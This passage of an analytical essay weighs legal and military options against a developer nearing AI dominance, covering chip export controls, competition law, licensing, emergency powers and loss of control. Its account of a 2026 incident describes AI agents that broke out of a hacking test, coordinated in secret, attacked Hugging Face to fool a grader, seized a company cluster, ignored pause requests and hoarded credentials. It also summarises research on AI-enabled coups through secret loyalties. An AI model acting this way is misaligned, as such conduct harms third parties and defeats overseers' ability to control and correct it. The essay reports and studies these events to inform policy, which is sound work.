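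China brought a WTO complaint against the chip controls in December 2022. The United States says that each state decides for itself when the exception applies. In 2019 a WTO panel rejected that reading in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia. It held that a panel may judge whether an emergency exists, and that political or economic differences do not amount to one on their own. But once there is an emergency, the state only has to name its security interest in good faith and show a minimally plausible link between that interest and its measures.

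B would have trouble showing an emergency if A had a clean record and the two states were on good terms, so even a peaceful refusal to sell chips might be unlawful. But the consequences for B would be mild. A could retaliate by raising tariffs, but probably not soon. The WTO's appeal body has had too few judges to hear cases since 2019, so a losing state can stall a ruling by appealing.

### Whether strict controls could provoke a war

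Some critics think this understates the danger, because a state cut off from a vital technology might fight to get it. They usually cite Japan in 1941. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets and in effect stopped selling it oil. Japan had been getting most of its oil from the United States. Its leaders could work out roughly when the navy would run out, and they attacked that December.

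The commitment problem explains why this can happen. In the worked example above, where war would destroy a tenth of what is at stake, the weaker state fights if it puts its rival's chance of dominance above about 17%. Suppose China put the chance of American dominance at 12% without chip controls and 20% with them. The controls alone would push China's estimate over the threshold. But if war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the threshold rises to about 26%, and China would wait. Both countries have nuclear weapons, so war would probably destroy much more than a fifth.

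In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate the risk of war as high if the US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide, and as medium if governments continue to regulate AI lightly. The high rating covers the whole US project, and keeping ahead of other countries is only one part of that, so the rating doesn't show how much of the risk would come from export controls.

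Controls might also reduce the pressure to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose either to pause or to race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe. The states are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly level. A state with a comfortable lead can pause more easily, so controls that widen the gap might help. But in a range of cases in the model, the leader pauses and the laggard keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. The model also leaves out the possibility that matters here, which is that the laggard goes to war.

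Four years of controls have so far brought complaints, lawsuits and trade retaliation, but no fighting. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on the day the November rule took effect and hugged briefly, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. China also makes its own chips, so it faces no deadline like the one Japan faced as its oil ran down.

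This doesn't show what strict controls would do, because China has never been fully cut off. If a million chips have reached China despite the controls, those leaks may have helped prevent a war. The risk of war would be greatest if the controls suddenly stopped all leaks while the United States seemed close to a decisive strategic advantage. Even then, the risk would probbe lower than that from bombing data centres, since China would have to start the war itself. A state that imposes such controls could lower the risk further by also showing credible restraint, for example by sharing the benefits of its AI systems.

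### The dialogue between the United States and China

The US and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. According to China's account in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the talks will cover the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the dialogue had been established. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release.

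After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). He also said the chip restrictions would stay. Xi called for closer coordination, while Trump said he opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI. The details of the incident channel were still unsettled (Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*).

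These plans mostly concern accidents. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate cyberattack, which would remove one cause of war. It would not show B how close A was to dominance, and neither side has offered to limit its training runs or admit inspectors. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations currently allow.

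Paul Triolo, another expert VOA interviewed, points out that each government would first need domestic rules requiring its AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on which incidents to share. So even this modest agreement depends on what each state can require of its own companies.

### Why competition law seldom reaches dominance

A's government might use competition law against a company that is becoming too powerful, but American courts do not punish monopoly power alone. In *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), the Supreme Court required proof that the company had wilfully acquired or kept its monopoly, rather than grown through "a superior product, business acumen, or historic accident". In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), it added that merely having monopoly power and charging monopoly prices is lawful, because the chance of such profits attracts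 talent and investment. Vattel said something similar about states that grow through good government.

European law allows a company to hold a dominant position but forbids it to abuse that position, and gives such a company a special responsibility not to distort competition.

In American law, *attempted* monopolisation requires a specific intent to monopolise, anticompetitive conduct, and a dangerous probability of success. These elements closely resemble Walzer's conditions of manifest intent, active preparation, and a serious risk from waiting. A developer that only trains a better model does not meet the first two elements, just as A did not meet the first two of Walzer's conditions.

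Competition law also uses "dominance" in a different sense, to mean that a company can raise prices or shut out rivals in a particular market. A developer with a tenth of the chatbot market could secretly be much closer to a system that nobody could resist than one with nine-tenths.

The courts are also slow. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020. A judge found against the company in August 2024 and decided on remedies in September 2025. If A's developer is months from finishing its system, a case that takes five years won't stop the developer.

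Merger control is the main exception, because it doesn't require anyone to have been harmed yet. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids a company from buying another's shares or assets if the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". In *Brown Shoe* (1962), the Supreme Court said Congress was concerned with "probabilities, not certainties". Companies must report large purchases in advance, and the government can ask a court to block them. It can also challenge a purchase decades later, as in 1957, when the Court applied section 7 to shares in General Motors that du Pont had bought around 1918.

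Merger law comes closest to a preventive rule, and it avoids Walzer's objection because blocking a merger kills no one. But it applies only when one company buys another. A government could use it to stop a leading developer from buying its nearest rival or a chipmaker, but not to stop a company that grew by training its own models.

Competition law can also hinder prevention. If three developers agreed to limit their training runs until they understood the risks better, a court might treat this as an illegal agreement to restrict output. A merger that ended a race between two reckless laboratories could violate section 7 of the Clayton Act even if it made everyone safer.

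### Powers that act before harm

Other laws regulate the technology itself, so they apply regardless of market power. They differ a good deal in what an official must show before acting.

| Power | Trigger | Standard of proof | Who reviews it | Can it be undone? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US chip export controls | Sale of a listed chip, or reason to know that it will serve restricted companies | The exporter must persuade the licensing office | Mostly the office itself | Yes, apart from lost time |
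| Merger control (section 7) | Purchase of shares or assets | Probable harm to competition | Federal courts | Often, by ordering a sale |
| European Commission's powers over AI models | A general-purpose model on the EU market | A breach of the rules, or a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk | EU courts | Yes, unless copies have spread |
| State audit and disclosure laws | Usually a threshold of computing power or revenue | Failure to meet the law's duties | State courts | Yes |
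| Licensing (proposed) | Plans to train or release a powerful model | The developer must show that the model is safe enough | Usually courts | Yes, by granting the licence later |
| Emergency and procurement powers | An official finding about defence or supply risks | Often just the official's judgment | Courts, usually afterwards | Yes, though the company may lose customers |

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

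These powers allow action before harm occurs, but they are poorly suited to preventing dominance. The Commission's code of practice names four systemic risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It doesn't include a developer's rise to dominance. The Act also mainly covers models on the European market and excludes military uses. A developer that kept its best model for internal research might fall outside it, and one in A could leave Europe and continue its work.

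American states have mostly relied on disclosure and audits. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Internal use matters because the first owner of a dominant system may never release it. State audit laws such as Illinois's SB 315 have outside auditors check what companies say about themselves.

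An audit gives a regulator or a court the evidence to stop a developer, but it can't stop one by itself. It might also give B better information than B's spies could. But an auditor who checks only whether a company has followed its own plan will pass a company that follows a weak one. A developer could also comply with every safety rule and still be about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

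A licensing law would go furthest. In 2023 the American senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to license advanced AI models, much as regulators license nuclear reactors and new drugs. Licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer, who doesn't get a licence if nobody can tell whether the system is dangerous. In a court case, the government would lose under the same uncertainty, because it has to prove the danger. Putting the burden on the developer is hard to justify for most products, but easier for one whose harm might be permanent.

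Licensing might protect the lead of the largest companies, because they can most easily handle the paperwork. It would also give officials great power over the industry if they could refuse a licence on vague grounds. A licensing law meant to prevent dominance would need conditions that address it, such as that no single person can command the system or that outsiders can inspect how the developer uses it.

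### Emergency and procurement powers

If no ordinary law reaches the developer in time, A's government might use emergency powers. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 has let presidents make companies put defence orders first and supply information about their industry. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to require reports on very large training runs, and President Trump revoked that executive order in 2025. A separate law on economic emergencies covers only threats with a substantial foreign source, so it is much better suited to action against a foreign developer than a domestic one.

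Courts can limit executive power even in wartime. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do so.

In 2026 the US government used coercive powers against an AI company. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's models without the company's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused to drop the bans, the department threatened to use the Defense Production Act and then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

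The government wanted fewer limits on what Anthropic's models could do for the armed forces, and was not trying to stop the company from becoming dominant. Legal powers with vague triggers and late review can be used to remove such limits as easily as to prevent dominance. What a government might do with a system it had seized is a further problem.

Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, also reports that California has sued OpenAI over hacking by its agents in the summer of 2026. The state more usually acts this way, after the harm has occurred.

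### Whether a legal check needs less justification than force

Blocking a merger or delaying a training run harms people much less than bombing them, so weaker evidence seems enough to justify it. In the earlier calculation, B gained by going to war if the chance of being trampled was above 10%. Suppose a regulator can suspend a project for 90 days with a fiftieth of the harm of that war, and that this gives inspectors enough time to remove any danger. The threshold would then fall to 0.2%.

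This argument would justify too much. On the figures in the earlier table of alarms, even a project that the analysts cleared has about a 0.3% chance of leading to trampling. By the argument's logic, the regulator should therefore suspend every project, including those that its own analysts think are safe. Burke complained that the balance of power always gave someone a reason to fight, and his complaint applies to mild legal measures as well.

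It is best to apply the check to everyone through a general rule. If every developer above a certain size must pass an inspection, the regulator doesn't need to suspect any of them, just as airport screeners don't need to suspect the passengers they check. An official who singles out one company needs better evidence, and the company should have a time limit on the check, a prompt appeal and compensation for mistakes. The November chip rule does poorly by this standard because it applies to companies based on where they are headquartered, and those companies have little access to an independent judge.

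Even a general rule can cause deaths if it delays new medicines, as sabotage can. But a regulator can limit this harm more easily than a saboteur can, because it can hear from the developer first and let the medical work continue.

Law is also backed by force, since the police can eventually enter the building of a developer that ignores a court order. But the developer can prevent this by complying at any time before then, and the police act for a government that has authority over it. A foreign state that bombs the developer has no such authority and gives the technicians it kills no chance to comply.

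B therefore has good reason to take its evidence to A's government before considering force, and to ask for an inspection or a pause under A's laws. If A has these powers and refuses to use them, that is some evidence that its officials plan to use the system against B. It is weaker evidence than B may think, because the officials might simply believe the developer.

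## Where the comparison with states fails

If A's government hears B's evidence and lets the developer continue, B may turn back to the theory of preventive war. That theory makes assumptions about the threatening actor that were roughly true of Louis XIV's France and Nasser's Egypt, but several of them are false of a company or an AI system. Some of these differences make early action easier to justify, and others make it harder.

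### A company has a government above it

Walzer thinks states may strike sooner than private persons may because states have "no police upon whom they can call". He compares a threatened state to a man in the wild west of American fiction, hunted by an enemy who has announced he will kill him. Walzer thinks the man may attack his hunter by surprise.

A's developer is subject to A's government, which can send inspectors and eventually the police, so the government has no need to treat the developer as an enemy. A rival company that fears the developer can go to court, and has no right to sabotage the training run. Among people who share a government, the case for early force is therefore weaker than Walzer's theory suggests, but the case for early legal action is stronger, because the police may stop someone before a private person would be justified in shooting him.

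B can reach A's police only through A's government, which is less likely to help if it shares the company's interests. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reports that in one week of June 2026, President Trump asked developers to submit their most powerful models for a voluntary review before release, ordered a framework for getting the most advanced AI to soldiers and intelligence officers, and said his team would look into a public ownership stake in AI companies. With such a stake, the government would be the industry's inspector, customer and part-owner. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) argues that nationalisation usually starts with equity stakes, procurement and security vetoes, and that by this definition it has already begun.

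Suppose A's treasury owns a fifth of a developer worth $1 trillion. An order that halves the company's value costs the treasury $100 billion. A's regulator might issue the order anyway, but B would be right to give the regulator's reassurances less weight. To that extent, B is again in the situation Walzer describes, with no police to rely on, though it would still have to meet the rest of his test.

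### Companies have property, not independence

Walzer permits a first strike when waiting would seriously risk a state's territorial integrity or political independence. These are worth defending because a people governs itself through them. A company has shareholders, contracts and buildings, and money can make up for the loss of most of what it owns.

So A's government may shut down the developer on much weaker evidence than it would need to attack a neighbour. Ackerman (2026) goes much further in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, arguing that the owners of the American AI companies hold a weapon of mass destruction, and that the public should seize it and give them "$20 and bus fare". But full compensation makes an early seizure easier to defend, because it protects the shareholders if the alarm turns out to be false, as most alarms may well be.

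This failure strengthens the case for early action by A's own government but adds very little to B's case. The data centre is on A's territory, so if B bombs it, B attacks A as well as the company. The guards also have the same right to live whoever employs them.

The developer can't claim self-defence either. If it used its AI agents to disable the inspectors' computers, it would be committing a crime and giving everyone current, specific evidence of hostile intent, which is otherwise hard to find.

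### Harm that nobody ordered

Walzer rejects any attack that does not "respond to the willful acts of an adversary". He assumes that someone decides to do harm and that others can look for signs of the decision. But in July 2026 a group of AI agents, without being told to, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and bring back a code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and it intended the agents to work in isolation. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model before the incident.

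Agents stuck on these tasks found a way to leave one another messages on a shared internal service. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the best outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents divided up the work, and some gave orders to others. A few sacrificed their own chances of passing to learn something useful to the group.

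They already had a way to work out the flags. But they believed an automated scorer would also check whether they had used the specified weakness, and hoped files at Hugging Face would show them how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway, partly because of a general tendency to help their peers. At least one agent judged that another was acting maliciously and refused to take part. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

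Whether these agents had a "manifest intent to injure" depends on what we mean by intent. They knowingly took a forbidden action against a third party, but they weren't trying to injure it. Some philosophers would deny that they intended anything. OpenAI itself clearly had no such intent. So under Walzer's test, nobody could have justified acting against OpenAI, even the day before the attack.

A standard based on carelessness would have given grounds to intervene much earlier. OpenAI admits in its technical report that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before agents gained control of Hugging Face servers. Staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI closed some of the gaps and resumed testing on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning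 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signals. An inspector with access to the alerts could reasonably have ordered a halt in June. The ground would have been the developer's liability for imposing risk on others, which doesn't require intent to harm.

Because this assumption fails, a developer's good intentions do not show that its system is safe, which strengthens the case for restraining the developer early.

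The effect on a foreign state's right to strike is the reverse. Suppose the agents had broken into B's defence ministry instead. B would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders working from A's territory with stolen credentials. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it with its own agents until 20 July. If B had asked A's government on 17 July, A could have sincerely denied everything and been wrong about where the attack came from.

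Attacks like this also make every other intrusion harder to interpret. Suppose that B detects ten serious intrusions from A each year and A's government ordered nine of them. If stray agents add another thirty, the chance that A's government ordered any given intrusion falls from 90% to less than 25%. B should therefore be slower to treat an intrusion as the start of a war, although the greater number of intrusions could alarm its ministers.

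One incident can't support very much, and the evidence about this one has gaps. OpenAI and the investigators agreed in advance on the questions, which didn't include whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that it misled them.

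### Models can be copied, and rivals follow

A trained model is a file, so unlike an army it can be in several places at once and be restored from a backup. A model with two trillion weights, at one byte each, fits on a portable drive, and an ordinary office connection of one gigabit a second could send it abroad in under five hours. Running thousands of copies requires a data centre, which B can find, but destroying the data centre would not destroy the model.

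If B is going to use force at all, this favours using it before the training run ends, but only because force may be useless once there is a finished model to copy.

It also means that B gains less by acting. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI predicted that many other models, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable abilities. It gave no date, and a company that has just had an accident has some reason to present the danger as one shared by the whole industry. But suppose the prediction is right, and three other developers are three, five and eight months behind A's. If B stops A's developer just before it finishes, B gains three months. To gain a year, B would have to stop all four, and some of them may be in countries it has no dispute with, or in B itself.

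Theft could shorten these delays further, since a thief needs only the model's weights and enough chips to run it. OpenAI responded to the incident partly by quarantining the weights of the model most responsible and tightening access to weights in general. These measures protect both other people and OpenAI's lead. An outsider can't easily tell which purpose a developer has in mind when it restricts access to its weights.

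A's promises are also easier to believe when rivals can catch up quickly. Patell and Guest point out that rivals who expect a lead to be temporary need to trust the leader's restraint only until the situation changes. A guarantee that has to last eight months is much easier to design than a permanent one, and A's government is less likely to change in that time.

On balance, copying weakens the case for attacking a single leader. It does less to weaken the case for limits on all developers, because those limits don't depend on who is ahead.

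### Whether lost power can be regained

In the old balance of power, defeat was seldom final. Prussia lost about half its territory in Napoleon's settlement of 1807, and six years later it fought in the coalition that defeated him. Napoleon depended on large numbers of soldiers and officials who could desert him, many of them from countries he had conquered. He also made mistakes and would eventually have died.

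A state with a decisive strategic advantage might need few people to obey it, and its AI systems wouldn't grow old. If so, B could never recover as Prussia did. This failed assumption strengthens the case for acting early more than any of the others, because the usual reason for patience is that a state can recover from having waited too long.

But this argument conflicts with other claims B might make about AI. If rivals can copy A's model or match it within months, A's advantage won't be permanent unless A uses those months to stop them. B would have to show that A could stop them and probably would. B would also be predicting a permanent advantage, which has never happened, even though people copy software every day.

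B's picture of a permanently dominant A also assumes that A can control its own systems. In the week after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. A government that couldn't prevent such breaches would have trouble maintaining its dominance over others for a century.

### The same model for medicine and war

Nuclear inspectors can learn something about a country's purpose by measuring its uranium, because most power reactors use fuel enriched to 5% or less, far below what a weapon needs. No comparable measurement can distinguish a medical AI model from a military one, because the same model may serve both purposes with different instructions.

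Patell and Guest note that the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million. The UnPopulist's *The Department of Defense Threatens to Appropriate an AI Company* quotes a Washington Post report that Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon partly over how its AI was used in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. All four companies also sell their models to ordinary offices. If every leading developer has a military contract, B can't use contracts to tell which of them is preparing for war.

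Partial government ownership of an AI company would make this worse. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whom Buntz quotes, predicts that nobody abroad would trust an AI company partly owned by the American government, just as the United States distrusts the Chinese firm Huawei. B's analysts would probably count all of such a company's work as military, including its cancer research.

The difference from older weapons is partly one of degree. Governments have argued for decades about whether particular reactors were for electricity or bombs. But converting a nuclear programme takes time and leaves traces, while a developer could move a finished model from drug design to military planning in an afternoon. B would get no warning, so it would have a stronger motive to act early. It would also have less evidence that A was planning anything, and would destroy more of value if it was wrong. B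 is therefore more tempted to attack preventively when this assumption fails, but the attack is no easier to justify.

Watching how A uses the model would help more than inspecting the model itself. If A let outsiders check which agencies had access and for what kinds of task, a sudden shift of most of A's computing power to the armed forces would be visible, just as a mobilisation is. A might well refuse, because the checks would reveal a good deal of secret information.

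### The government that stops the company

The classical writers never had to consider a threatened party that stops a dangerous actor by absorbing it. A's government could do this now by seizing the developer to keep a few executives from becoming dominant. It would then control the system that would have made them dominant, in addition to the army it already has.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that an actor with dominant AI capability would be dangerous even in a democracy, because AI systems could do the work of the soldiers and officials a would-be dictator has always needed. A coup can fail when those people refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but an elite unit refused to storm the parliament building.

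Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could be used to seize power. A leader might openly replace people with AI systems that are loyal to him personally instead of to the law. Someone might build secret loyalties into systems that other people trust, so that the systems would later serve him. Or a small group might keep exclusive access to the best models and use them to plan a coup or develop weapons before anyone else could respond. The danger can come from the head of a company, a general or the head of government.

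A government takeover reduces the risk that the company's executives will misuse the system, but it may increase the risk that government officials will. While the developer is private, a president who wants to misuse its system needs the company's cooperation. Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits for the Pentagon shows that a private company can act as a check, whether or not its limits were right. Nobody could have refused if the government had owned the model.

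Some people in the AI industry expect the government to take it over, and a few see advantages in that. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he didn't think this very likely on the current path. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks.) The best argument for his view is that an elected government answers to courts, legislators and voters, while a chief executive mostly doesn't. That is true of a government that still needs these people's cooperation, but it becomes less true as the government's AI systems improve.

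Ackerman complains that the companies are embedding themselves in the security state. Seizing them could easily complete that process, unless the new owner were a public body that the security agencies didn't control. Kalash's milder proposal, small public stakes without voting rights, avoids putting officials in command but wouldn't stop a dangerous project.

The possibility of a coup therefore weakens the case for early seizure and strengthens the case for dividing control before anyone has the finished system. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules that stop AI systems from helping with coups, audits for secret loyalties, and sharing access to the strongest capabilities among several parties. A government can adopt these measures without owning the developer. They would be more credible without government ownership, because the company and the government could then watch each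 other.

B also has good reason to press for divided control of the system while A is still a democracy. Walzer gives almost every state a right to defend itself, but he says in a footnote that a government that rules violently against the will of its own people may forfeit that right, even against a foreign invasion. If A's president used the system to seize power at home, his regime would have a weaker moral claim against B. But he would also have the system, and nobody left inside A to restrain him, so B would have its best moral argument for attacking at about the time an attack had become hopeless.

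### When the AI system is the dominant actor

A president who used AI to seize power would have to let it do work that people once did, and would probably get rid of the people best placed to notice if it disobeyed him. The system might then end up in control instead of him.

Many of the usual questions about the threatening actor would then have no answer. An AI system out of control has no citizens, territory or past relations with its neighbours. It also has no cities that B could threaten in order to deter it, and A's government would be among its first victims.

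Loss of control is a separate ground for preventive action from the balance of power. In a contest for power, the leading actor's gain is its rival's loss, so the leader wants to finish building its AI system and the rival wants to stop it. If the system escapes control, both lose, so the leader has its own reasons to stop.

Suppose that A gains 100 by completing a system that it can control, and B loses 100. If the system escapes, each loses 1,000. Let *r* be the chance of escape. A then expects

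100(1 − r) − 1,000r,

which is negative once *r* is above one in eleven, or about 9%. B expects to lose by A's project whatever *r* is. So below 9% the two states want opposite things, and above 9% they both want the project to stop. B may then achieve more by showing A evidence about *r* than by bombing anything.

This assumes that nobody else will build the system if A stops. Suppose B has a project with the same risk and will finish it if A doesn't. Let *r* be 20%. A expects −120 from going ahead and −280 from stopping alone. Stopping alone is worse because A would face the same chance of disaster and would be the weaker party if things went well. If both stop, each gets 0. A will therefore go ahead unless B stops too, even though A thinks the project is a bad bet.

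A preventive attack by a rival makes sense as a way to defend the balance of power, but it does not reduce the risk of losing control of an AI system. If B destroys A's data centre and then completes its own system, the chance that an AI escapes is still 20%, and B has added the risk of a war.

The case is hard when the two governments disagree about *r*. If A's officials put it at 5%, they expect to gain 45 by continuing, and they will suspect that B is exaggerating the danger because it is behind. Evidence that both sides can examine is therefore very valuable. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the Hugging Face attack a major "warning shot" that might be the last, and OpenAI also uses the term.

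The attack shows that agents can ignore their instructions in large numbers, organise themselves, and get past the controls of the company that built them, but not that they were trying to rule anyone. They were trying to pass a test, and they often got in one another's way. According to OpenAI, some ignored requests from other agents to pause. This is arguably a long way from a system that takes over the world, but some agents had also stopped working on their own tasks and begun collecting passwords and access for whatever the group might need later, which is closer to the loss of control that people worry about.

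The risk of losing control of an AI system strengthens the case for acting early more than a rival's ambition does. Nobody can wait for a declaration of hostile intent, because there may never be one, and once the system has escaped there may be no government left to bargain with. This risk supports a joint halt by A and B, with inspections on both sides, but it gives neither a reason to attack the other and continue development alone.

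A joint halt also requires each side to admit its accidents. After the July attack, OpenAI told Hugging Face what it had found and gave outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts. It kept the right to remove confidential information and limited how much of the agents' reasoning the investigators could print. Wijk and colleagues say they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of their wording decisions but not their conclusions.

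Governments would have the same problem, but worse. If government A reports that its AI agents have escaped, and government B treats the report as proof that A is building a weapon, A will hide the next escape. Rules for this kind of danger have to make it safe for A to tell B when something has gone wrong, but a state that fears for the balance of power will look for such admissions to use against A.
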